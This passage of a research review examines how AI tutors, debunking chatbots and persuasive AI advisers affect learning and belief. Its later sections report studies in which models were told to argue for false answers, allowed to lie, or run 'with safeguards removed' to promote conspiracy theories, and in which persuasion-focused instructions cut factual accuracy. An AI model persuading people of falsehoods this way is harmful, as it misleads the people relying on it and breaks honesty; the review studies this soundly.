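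**Some tests closely match the practice problems.** A student who has practised finding a line parallel to another can find a second one by repeating the steps with new numbers. A question about perpendicular lines would better test whether they understood slope. Tests that closely match the practice problems favour whichever group got through more of them, which is usually the group with AI. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a review by Su and colleagues that found few studies of AI and maths using standardised tests. The bias towards the group that practised more makes the GPT Tutor result more telling, since its users solved far more of the practice problems and took an exam built around them, but showed no detectable gain.

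**Some comparison groups got less study time.** A class that has an hour with an AI tutor on top of its usual maths lessons studies for an hour longer than a class that has only the lessons. *LLAMA LIMA* reports larger effects where AI supplemented a teacher's instruction and where students spent more hours on it. AI may well work best alongside a teacher, but extra study time would produce the same pattern.

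Contractor and Reyes included only randomised trials with a no-AI control group and a test taken without AI, so 0.19 is probably the best available guide to what students learned. It isn't directly comparable with 0.52, because the two analyses cover different subjects and different kinds of study. It also averages very different results, and some of the largest came from small trials in health education. In one of these, 70 dental students took a ten-question exam and the ChatGPT group came out 0.52 ahead. Nearly all of the tests came soon after the teaching ended, so the figure is weak evidence about retention.

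### Which kinds of help teach?

The Turkish trial can't show whether hints teach more than answers, as designers of AI tutors often assume. It included few classrooms, and even with more it couldn't have isolated the effect of hints, because GPT Tutor and GPT Base differed in several ways. GPT Tutor gave hints, but it also had the correct solutions, while GPT Base was wrong about half the time.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI and randomly steered some of them towards working with it instead of handing it the task. In four, those learners did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. That count overstates the support, because one of the four is the Turkish trial, and the 0.18 advantage they count for GPT Tutor was within the margin of error in the reanalysis. The largest effect comes from Hou and colleagues (2026), who split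 95 undergraduates into three groups. Students who followed a structured sequence of prompts scored 0.86 higher than those with only lecture slides, while those who used the AI however they liked scored about the same as the slides group. In the other two experiments, steering made no detectable difference to what students knew. One was the Munich trial. In the other, written advice on using ChatGPT led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

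Students can also learn from full solutions. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) tested 274 people on four areas of maths. Those given worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. The difference between ChatGPT's solutions and those written by human tutors was small enough to be due to chance. This fits the cover-letter experiments, where seeing a good example was enough for people to learn.

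Hints only work if the student can take the next step. A student who doesn't know what a slope is will get little from a question about the slopes of parallel lines. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* found no earlier research on whether tutors that withhold answers change their approach when a student stays stuck.

**Trying before getting help** has less support than its popularity suggests. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin two extracts from an economics textbook. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on a later exam than those with only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial gives no evidence that making students wait improves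 learning, but the delay also left them less time with the tutor, so reading alone may still have been useful.

The evidence that **feedback** helps students learn comes largely from older software. Contractor and Reyes cite a review by Escueta and colleagues (2020), which found encouraging results for programs that adjust to a student's level or offer targeted practice with immediate feedback, especially in maths. Results with language models are less clear so far. Dai and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese physics students AI feedback on their homework for five weeks. In two experiments, the effects on the end-of-term exam ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations, none distinguishable from zero.

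The amount of work that students still do themselves may matter more than any of these features. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's. A week later, without ChatGPT, their essays and test scores were slightly worse than the control group's. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only about half a dozen such students and they chose to work that way. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of Chinese secondary students. The loss in exam scores from using AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well.

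*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a commercial maths platform, using millions of interactions over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Neither pattern proves that rushing was the cause, because students who rush may differ from those who don't, and the platform study had no random assignment. If rushing was the cause, that would help explain why AI did well at Middlebury, where both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task and students with AI used more of that time for reading and searching. Homework has no fixed period, so a student who gets the answers from a chatbot can stop early.

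## Can talking with an AI correct false beliefs for good?

Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landings may be more attached to that belief than a student is to a wrong answer about slopes, and often has a long list of reasons for believing it. Many psychologists have argued that evidence can do little to change such beliefs because they meet a need, such as the need to feel in control or unusual. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another possible explanation, that earlier corrections failed because they were too general to answer each believer's own reasons.

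### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In two experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who gave a rating of at least 50. A randomly chosen group then discussed the theory with the model, which had been given their reasons and instructions to talk them out of it. The control group chatted with the model about firefighters, pets or the American medical system. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

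Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the dialogue group than in the control group in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). These differences are roughly a fifth of people's initial belief. Most people became less confident in the theory but didn't come to reject it. In the first experiment, 27% of the dialogue group ended below 50, meaning they leaned towards thinking the theory was false.

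The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months. At two months, average belief was within 0.03 points of its level straight after the conversation. The interval for this difference, about −2.2 to 2.3, rules out all but a small rebound, so the result is better evidence of persistence than a non-significant difference usually provides. About 14% of people missed the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

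The exact figures may be slightly off. In 2026 the journal Science, which published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, which reduced the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044. The corrected data still showed a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

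Later studies found similar effects for other conspiracy theories. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested one of the oldest kinds. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested new theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, within days of the event. Members of the original team worked on several of these studies, but a separate group in the Netherlands and Germany also found that chatbots reduced belief (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

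### Which ingredient does the work?

The dialogues might have worked because of the evidence, or because people trusted the AI to be neutral, enjoyed having a patient listener or gave in to the amount of text. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the dialogues at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

| What the researchers changed | Experiment | People | Average fall in belief |
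|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard dialogue) | 1 | 333 | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 1 | 127 | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be brief | 1 | 137 | 13.8 |
| Told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 1 | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 1 | 131 | 11.9 |
| Left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 1 | 164 | 13.3 |
| Took the first rating before people set out their evidence | 1 | 137 | 10.3 |
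| Told the AI to avoid facts and argument | 1 | 129 | 3.8 |
| Nothing (standard dialogue) | 2 | 336 | 14.6 |
| Replaced the dialogue with one tailored message | 2 | 364 | 11.8 |
| Had people discuss an unrelated topic | 2 | 203 | 1.4 |

Only one change in the first experiment clearly weakened the effect. When the AI had to persuade without facts or argument, belief fell by about 7 points less than in the standard dialogue (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). The AI still told people that their theory was false, so hearing an AI disagree does not seem to be enough. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Dialogues that addressed a person's specific claim reduced belief more than just stating that the claim was wrong.

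The other results are less precise than they look. With groups of this size, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. For example, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds might have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by as much as 2.5. The experiment shows that the effect can occur even when the AI doesn't seem neutral, but apparent neutrality might still make a difference.

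In the version that avoided facts, the AI instead used many more stories and analogies, and 91% of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. This may have irritated believers, in which case some of the lost effect came from what the AI added. The researchers' analysis of the conversations makes that unlikely to be the main reason for the lost effect, because belief fell further when the AI relied more on evidence and rebuttal, while the use of stories had little relation to the change in belief. But the researchers didn't randomly assign these differences between conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment itself.

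More facts don't necessarily help. The brief version used half as many words and a third fewer factual claims with no detectable loss of effect, and a single message kept an estimated 79% of the standard dialogue's effect (58% to 101%). A believer may need only the few facts that bear on their own reasons. If someone thinks the moon landings were staged because the flag seems to wave, it helps to learn that a rod along the top edge held it out, but a general case for the Apollo programme wouldn't address that reason.

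Trust in the source still matters somewhat. In three experiments with 2,594 people, those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, though the effect was still about 11 points among people with fairly low trust. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found similar drops in belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased.

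All this suggests that many believers respond to evidence tailored to them. It doesn't show that they can tell good evidence from bad. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories.

### A month of checking the news with AI

If a chatbot convinces Maya that the flag had a rod in it, it has corrected one of her beliefs, but it may not have improved her *discernment*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied this ability in 67 people over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*.

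The items were news headlines with images, half real and half AI-generated. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and web search, and judged them again. They then judged four new items without the chatbot.

Accuracy was about 21 points higher after people discussed items with the chatbot than before. This slightly overstates the chatbot's benefit, because the researchers had removed 6 of their original 55 items that it misjudged. When people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The published statistics imply an interval of about 7 to 24 points for this drop.

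The decline came almost entirely from missed fakes. If people had only become readier to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen, but it barely changed. This suggests that they became worse at telling real items from fakes during those tests, although the data can't rule out a rise of up to about 9 points in accuracy on real items.

It is unclear whether the chatbot caused this decline, because the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People took the final test of each session after four conversations of up to nine rounds, and by the third session they may have been tired of the exercise. The scores from the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, because people were fresh and hadn't used the chatbot for two weeks. Those scores were 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with an interval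 from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall in end-of-session scores came partly from short-term dependency or fatigue.

The items may also have become harder. Each person saw a random selection, but the researchers had only 49 items, "distributed across three study phases". If that means each session had its own set, a few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could explain much of the decline. The article's main text doesn't compare the difficulty of the items from week to week.

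The study is therefore reasonable evidence that three sessions with a persuasive chatbot didn't make people much better at spotting fakes, but only weak evidence that the chatbot made them worse.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary of the study for the public, also says that chatbots should guide people's reasoning instead of giving answers. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to spot more fakes on their own afterwards, but the correlation was only 0.29 and barely significant, and the researchers tested up to 21 such habits without correcting for the number of tests. The chatbot also adapted to each person, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well.

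### Giving the verdict or guiding the reasoning

The Althea experiment is a better test of guidance, because Churina and colleagues randomly assigned people either to read the system's verdict or to explore the evidence step by step. Both kinds of help raised accuracy equally at the time, but neither helped people judge new claims ten days later.

The guided version gave people four ways to examine a claim: checking the source, looking up existing fact-checks, breaking the claim into smaller questions, and comparing the strongest arguments on each side. People who used it made about twice as many checks per claim as those who read a verdict, and they reported using more of these strategies ten days later, but they were no more accurate. Learning to carry out checks may be easier than learning which evidence should decide whether a claim is true.

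The study may not have tested guidance alone, though. Churina and colleagues say the guided version withheld a verdict, but elsewhere in the article they write that its users received one after reviewing the evidence. If so, people in both groups could wait to be told the answer.

In the study by Churina and colleagues, the two AI groups gained about 25 points in accuracy during the session. They later judged new claims about as well as the control group, which had read unrelated news. The three groups were randomly assigned, and their results don't support the paper's conclusion that the help that most improves accuracy at the time is the least likely to leave people able to check claims alone.

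The case for a trade-off depends on the people who searched for themselves. The researchers recruited this group separately, and fewer than half of them returned for the second session. Churina and colleagues report that the group's advantage on new claims survives a worst-case adjustment for the dropouts. But the adjustment can't address a simpler explanation, which is that people who had spent the first session searching may have searched again in the second test, which was meant to be done without tools but was taken online. Their similar scores in the two sessions (73% and 77%) would fit with that. Searching also doesn't reliably help people. Churina and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aslett and others in which searching online to evaluate misinformation could increase belief in it.

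### Why some corrections last longer

Althea's corrections faded much faster than those in the conspiracy experiments. Among people who read Althea's verdicts and completed both sessions, accuracy on the original claims fell from 85% to 58% in ten days, while the drop in conspiracy belief had hardly shrunk after two months.

The two kinds of study differ in several ways that could explain this. The conspiracy believers had chosen the topic themselves, cared about it enough to describe their evidence, and spent the whole conversation on that one belief. Althea's users judged several claims that the researchers had picked, many of which they may never have thought about before. It is easier to forget which of five unfamiliar claims was false than to forget a flaw in the best argument for something you believed. The studies also used different measures, and a small drift in confidence can turn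 a right verdict into a wrong one but moves a 100-point rating only slightly. This explanation is a guess, because no study has varied these features at random. It would also have to account for Corbett and Tangen's study of myths about psychology, where the correction faded somewhat even though each person discussed only one belief.

Repetition may also have hurt Althea's results. People tend to believe a claim more when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The news readers had no correction to forget, but their accuracy on the original claims still fell from 58% to 49%, and they scored 61% on the new ones. The original claims may have been harder. Either way, researchers who retest a corrected belief need a comparison group that has seen the same claim just as often.

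### Better judgment or blanket suspicion?

The conspiracy dialogues did seem to affect beliefs that participants had not discussed with the AI. In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked about 15 widespread conspiracy theories. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points in the dialogue group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Belief in the theories that participants had accepted at the start fell by 9.4 points in the dialogue group and 3.3 in the control group, and a difference of about 5 points remained after two months.

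This looks like transfer, but all 15 theories were false, so someone who became suspicious of every conspiracy theory would get the same result as someone who had learned to weigh evidence. Suppose Maya rates some false theories and some true ones:

| Maya's average belief | False theories | True theories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dialogue | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| After learning to weigh evidence | 40 | 75 | 35 |
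| After becoming suspicious of all of them | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Her belief in false theories falls by ten points either way, but she gets better at telling true theories from false ones only in the first case. Blanket suspicion would also have led her to dismiss the tobacco industry's real conspiracy.

In Costello and colleagues' study, about 1% of participants discussed a conspiracy theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI had no detectable effect on belief in these theories, and this differed from the result for false theories by about 21 points (8 to 33). So the AI probably wasn't talking people out of whatever they believed. But this doesn't show how participants would treat a true theory they hadn't discussed. The first experiment asked everyone about three true theories, which is the right kind of check, though the article's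 main results leave them out.

A full test of correction therefore has to measure related true beliefs, as well as retest the targeted belief, test new items, and include a delay and a comparison group.

| Study | Delayed test of the beliefs discussed | True items | New items | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Two months | Three theories | 15 false theories | Neutral chat |
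| *Just the Facts* | None | None | None | Neutral chat, in one of two experiments |
| Rani and colleagues | Two weeks, but left out of the analysis | Half of the items | In every session | None |
| Churina and colleagues | Ten days | Some claims | Five claims after ten days | Unrelated news |

The conspiracy experiments come closest to a full test of correction, and they would need only a small change to test discernment too. At the two-month follow-up, researchers could present equal numbers of true and false theories that nobody had discussed, along with the evidence for each. The true ones would have to be obscure, like Operation Northwoods, a 1962 plan by American generals to stage attacks and blame Cuba, because people could otherwise recognise them from memory without judging the evidence.

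## How can better-informed belief be told from persuasion?

In most of the experiments on correcting beliefs, the AI argued for the truth, so a person's right answer at the end doesn't show whether they weighed the AI's evidence or just gave in to it. If a chatbot tells Maya that a rod held up the flag on the moon, she may understand why that explains the waving, or she may accept anything a chatbot says fluently. Researchers can test this by varying whether the AI argues for the truth or for a falsehood. The AI should convince people of falsehoods less often than truths if they respond to good evidence, but equally often if they respond to fluency.

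### The truth advantage

The *truth advantage* is the rate at which an AI persuades people of true claims minus the rate at which it persuades them of false ones. Both rates are best measured only among people who start out disagreeing with the AI, since the others already hold its answer. If an AI persuades 80% of these people when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, its truth advantage is 30 percentage points.

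People can become much more accurate without any truth advantage. Suppose they get half of a set of two-option questions right on their own, and adopt the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, whatever its merit. When the AI is right, half of them already agree with it and 80% of the others switch, so 90% end up right. When it is wrong, the only people who end up right are the 10% who started right and refused to switch. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the questions, their accuracy is

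0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*).

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy with no truth advantage (80% switch either way) | Accuracy with a 30-point truth advantage (80% and 50% switch) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 83.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 44.5% |

In the middle column, all of the change comes from the AI and none from people's own judgment. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people in this column gain 32 points, almost as much as people who can recognise some bad arguments. The difference between the two groups becomes obvious only when the AI is often wrong, so it is hard to detect in a study with a very accurate AI.

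### Following an AI that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that varied whether the AI argued for the truth. People first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. One asked whether a swimming pool's water level rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first three experiments, people got about half of the questions right.

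They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. The researchers had told the adviser to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the person. Some people learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

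| Experiment | Feedback | Question in the fifth conversation | Switched to the helpful adviser's answer | Switched to the unhelpful adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | One the person was unsure about | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | One the person was unsure about | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | One the person had right and was sure about | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | One the person had right and was sure about | 38% | 48% |

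The third experiment is the most informative because it assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people followed the helpful adviser much more often than the unhelpful one. But the adviser was always wrong in the fifth conversation, and people had started out right and 95% confident on average. So the 67% who followed the helpful adviser, after it had given four correct answers, gave up a correct belief for a false one.

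Feedback seems to have taught people how reliable the adviser was, without making them much better at judging individual arguments. Other participants, who got only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer and no argument, also followed a source with a good record more often than one with a bad record (25% against 6%).

Without feedback, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of people and a helpful one persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. People's trust seems to have started high and fallen only when feedback confirmed the adviser's errors.

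Noticing errors didn't necessarily stop people from following bad advice. In the second experiment, participants rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed both equally often. In the first, participants rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7, and 61% still took its answer in the last conversation.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the questions were counterintuitive, nobody earned money for right answers, and the AI disagreed with everyone in the fifth conversation. All participants in the first three experiments were students at one university.

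### When the truth did help

In the fifth conversation of the first two experiments, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. In the first experiment, it persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues then combined 677 disagreements from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the AI's track record couldn't explain the result. In these, the AI persuaded 81% of people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

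The researchers estimate that this advantage grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about 1 point for those who were 50% sure to 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Most of the increase came from people who had started out right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated share who gave in fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had started out wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

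This may be because the confident people who were right often knew something relevant. Someone who understands why the pool level falls, rather than guessing, can check a bad argument against what they know. Confidence is no substitute for that knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The argument itself also seemed to matter. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Correct one-line hints changed 25% of minds, and incorrect ones changed 32%. If right answers just seemed more plausible once somebody pointed them out, correct hints should also have changed more minds than incorrect ones.

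Part of the advantage may have come from the AI's failures instead of people's judgment. The AI sometimes abandoned its position, nearly always when that position was false. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The AI had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, and gave up 54% of the time. When the researchers excluded the 12 conversations in the combined data where the AI conceded, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Excluding them all may be too strict, because some people may have won those arguments by reasoning well.

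### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants given the same instructions to persuade. People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a human. A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

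Human advisers may have gained little from being right because they explained right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth, compared with about 5% for the AI. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Debating skill may not close the gap, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

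In the last conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones, a truth advantage of 32 points. The AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, an advantage of 15 points. The AI's advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference between the human and AI advantages could also be due to chance. The human advantage was largest when advisers had to argue against their own original answer. In that case they succeeded 74% of the time with true claims and 26% with false ones, compared with 56% and 43% when they argued for their own answer.

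So a truth advantage can come from an adviser who argues badly for things they don't believe, as well as from a listener who judges arguments well. If better AI systems can defend either side equally well, the adviser's contribution to that advantage will shrink. Jones and colleagues cite some evidence of this from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where a single adviser had a weaker truth advantage when it was a better debater.

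### Political persuasion and accuracy

Political opinions can seldom be scored as right or wrong, so researchers usually can't calculate a truth advantage for them, but they can check the factual claims an AI makes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 issues. They checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that about 81% were accurate.

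The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. But only 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

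Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the false claims did the persuading by telling one model to make information up. It made more false claims but didn't become detectably more persuasive. Persuasion was instead associated with the number of checkable claims, with about 0.3 points more opinion change per claim. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a short conversation may run out of accurate ones, and people seem to respond to the number of claims without being able to check whether they are accurate.

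Models can become more persuasive with only a small loss of accuracy, though. When a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained.

### AI that promotes conspiracy theories

Researchers can compare true and false conclusions more directly by using conspiracy theories. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

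| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much, on average, as it lowered it. People in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them. But GPT-4o moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

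The instruction to use only accurate arguments created a clear truth advantage. In about 15% of conversations, the AI didn't argue for the conspiracy theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was less convincing than before. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was asked to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

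This result is encouraging about how developers might protect people, but it isn't evidence that people judged the arguments better, because the AI had less material for its arguments. Accurate claims can also mislead when they leave out context. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, its arguments for a theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points.

### Evidence that truth persuades better

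*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that AI advice was substantially more persuasive when it was correct, even on a subject where people had strong views. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. When the adviser disagreed with a participant, it corrected those who were wrong 74.7% of the time and misled those who were right 50.7% of the time.

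Despite this truth advantage of 24 points, overall accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser was right only half the time, less often than the people it advised, so it had more chances to mislead people who were right than to correct people who were wrong. Based on the published percentages, its disagreements led people to correct about 62 wrong answers and abandon about 71 right ones.

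Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for right answers in a ten-question quiz. On each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, also paid for success, argued for a randomly chosen answer. The results for Claude can show a large truth advantage, none or a moderate one, depending on how researchers calculate it:

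- **By final answers,** the advantage is large. People were right 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for the right answer. When it argued for the wrong one, 44.9% ended up wrong. That is a difference of about 37 points.
- **By change in accuracy,** there is no advantage. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it didn't.
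- **By the share of people it could have moved,** the advantage is moderate. Claude corrected 12.2 of every 29.8 wrong answers, or 41%, and overturned 15.1 of every 70.2 right ones, or 22%. This is an advantage of about 19 points.

The last calculation is the fairest because it takes into account that most people would have been right anyway, but it assumes that nobody moved away from the answer Claude was defending. As the quiz went on, people became less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, by about 1.6 points per question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not detectably change.

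| Test | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when it was wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, AI, first conversation | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| Jones and colleagues, AI, last conversation | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Jones and colleagues, human advisers, last conversation | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI | 75% | 51% | 24 points |
| Liu and colleagues, AI (estimated) | 41% | 22% | 19 points |

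Another way to test whether the true side has an advantage is to have two copies of the same AI argue opposite sides. Because the AI then supports both answers, simply trusting it can't improve accuracy, so any gain must come from something that favours the true side. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two opposing advisers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. However, the debate group started lower, and the difference between the two final scores could be due to chance.

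### Why the studies disagree

The most promising explanation for this variation is how much people knew beforehand. The truth advantage was close to zero when Jones and colleagues chose questions people were unsure about, and when Costello and colleagues asked people for conspiracy theories they were unsure about. It was larger when people were confident, had strong views on the subject or could answer most of the questions on their own. If this explanation is right, the truth advantage is smallest when people know little about a subject, which is a common reason to ask an AI about it.

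The studies also differed in what the AI could say. Rahman and colleagues gave their advisers real scientific sources to cite. This may have made false claims harder to defend, as the instruction to be accurate did for conspiracy theories. Payment may also have mattered, since it gave people in the quiz a reason to think carefully. No study has varied all of these features, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

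### Does the person understand the reasons?

A truth advantage describes how a group responds to arguments, so it can't show whether Maya has understood one. Asking her to explain and defend her answer is a more direct check.

In the canoe question, while the canoe holds the rock up, the rock pushes aside its own weight in water. On the bottom of the pool, it pushes aside only its own volume. Rock is denser than water, so this is less water, and the level falls. Someone who only remembers that the answer is "falls" can't explain why. But repeating a reason doesn't show that someone is better informed, because an AI arguing for "rises" could say that the rock now takes up space in the pool, and someone it misled could repeat that just as fluently.

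A better test would be to ask Maya about a different case. If she moves a log from the canoe into the water and it floats, the water level stays the same. She can work that out from the right explanation but not from the wrong one.

None of these persuasion studies tested understanding in this way. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had fallen to say in a sentence or two what they had found persuasive. The answers supported the conclusion that facts were the main reason belief fell, but naming a persuasive point is much easier than defending it against a new objection.

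### Do related beliefs change too?

Someone who has understood a claim should also change their mind about things that follow from it. Carro and colleagues tested this. For example, a person who learned from a debate about American policy in the 1970s that supersonic airliners existed should then be more likely to accept that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debates and 58.4% on related questions afterwards. Carro and colleagues describe this as transfer, but the difference was far from statistically significant, and the related questions may have been easier.

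Experiments on the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump provide stronger evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that, among people who had discussed the first attempt with a debunking AI, the odds of later thinking that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden were about half those in the control groups.

However, related beliefs can also move together when an AI misleads people. Costello and colleagues found that when the AI argued for one conspiracy theory, belief in others it hadn't mentioned rose too, just as arguing against one lowered belief in others. Consistent changes across related beliefs may therefore show that people have taken an argument seriously, but they don't show that the argument was good.

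The timing of the questions can also matter. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message from an AI. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted substantially early and then moved partway back. The researchers also had 76 people rate related beliefs before and after a conversation, but they used the ratings to test computer simulations of people rather than to check whether the beliefs changed consistently.

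### Does the belief yield to good counter-evidence?

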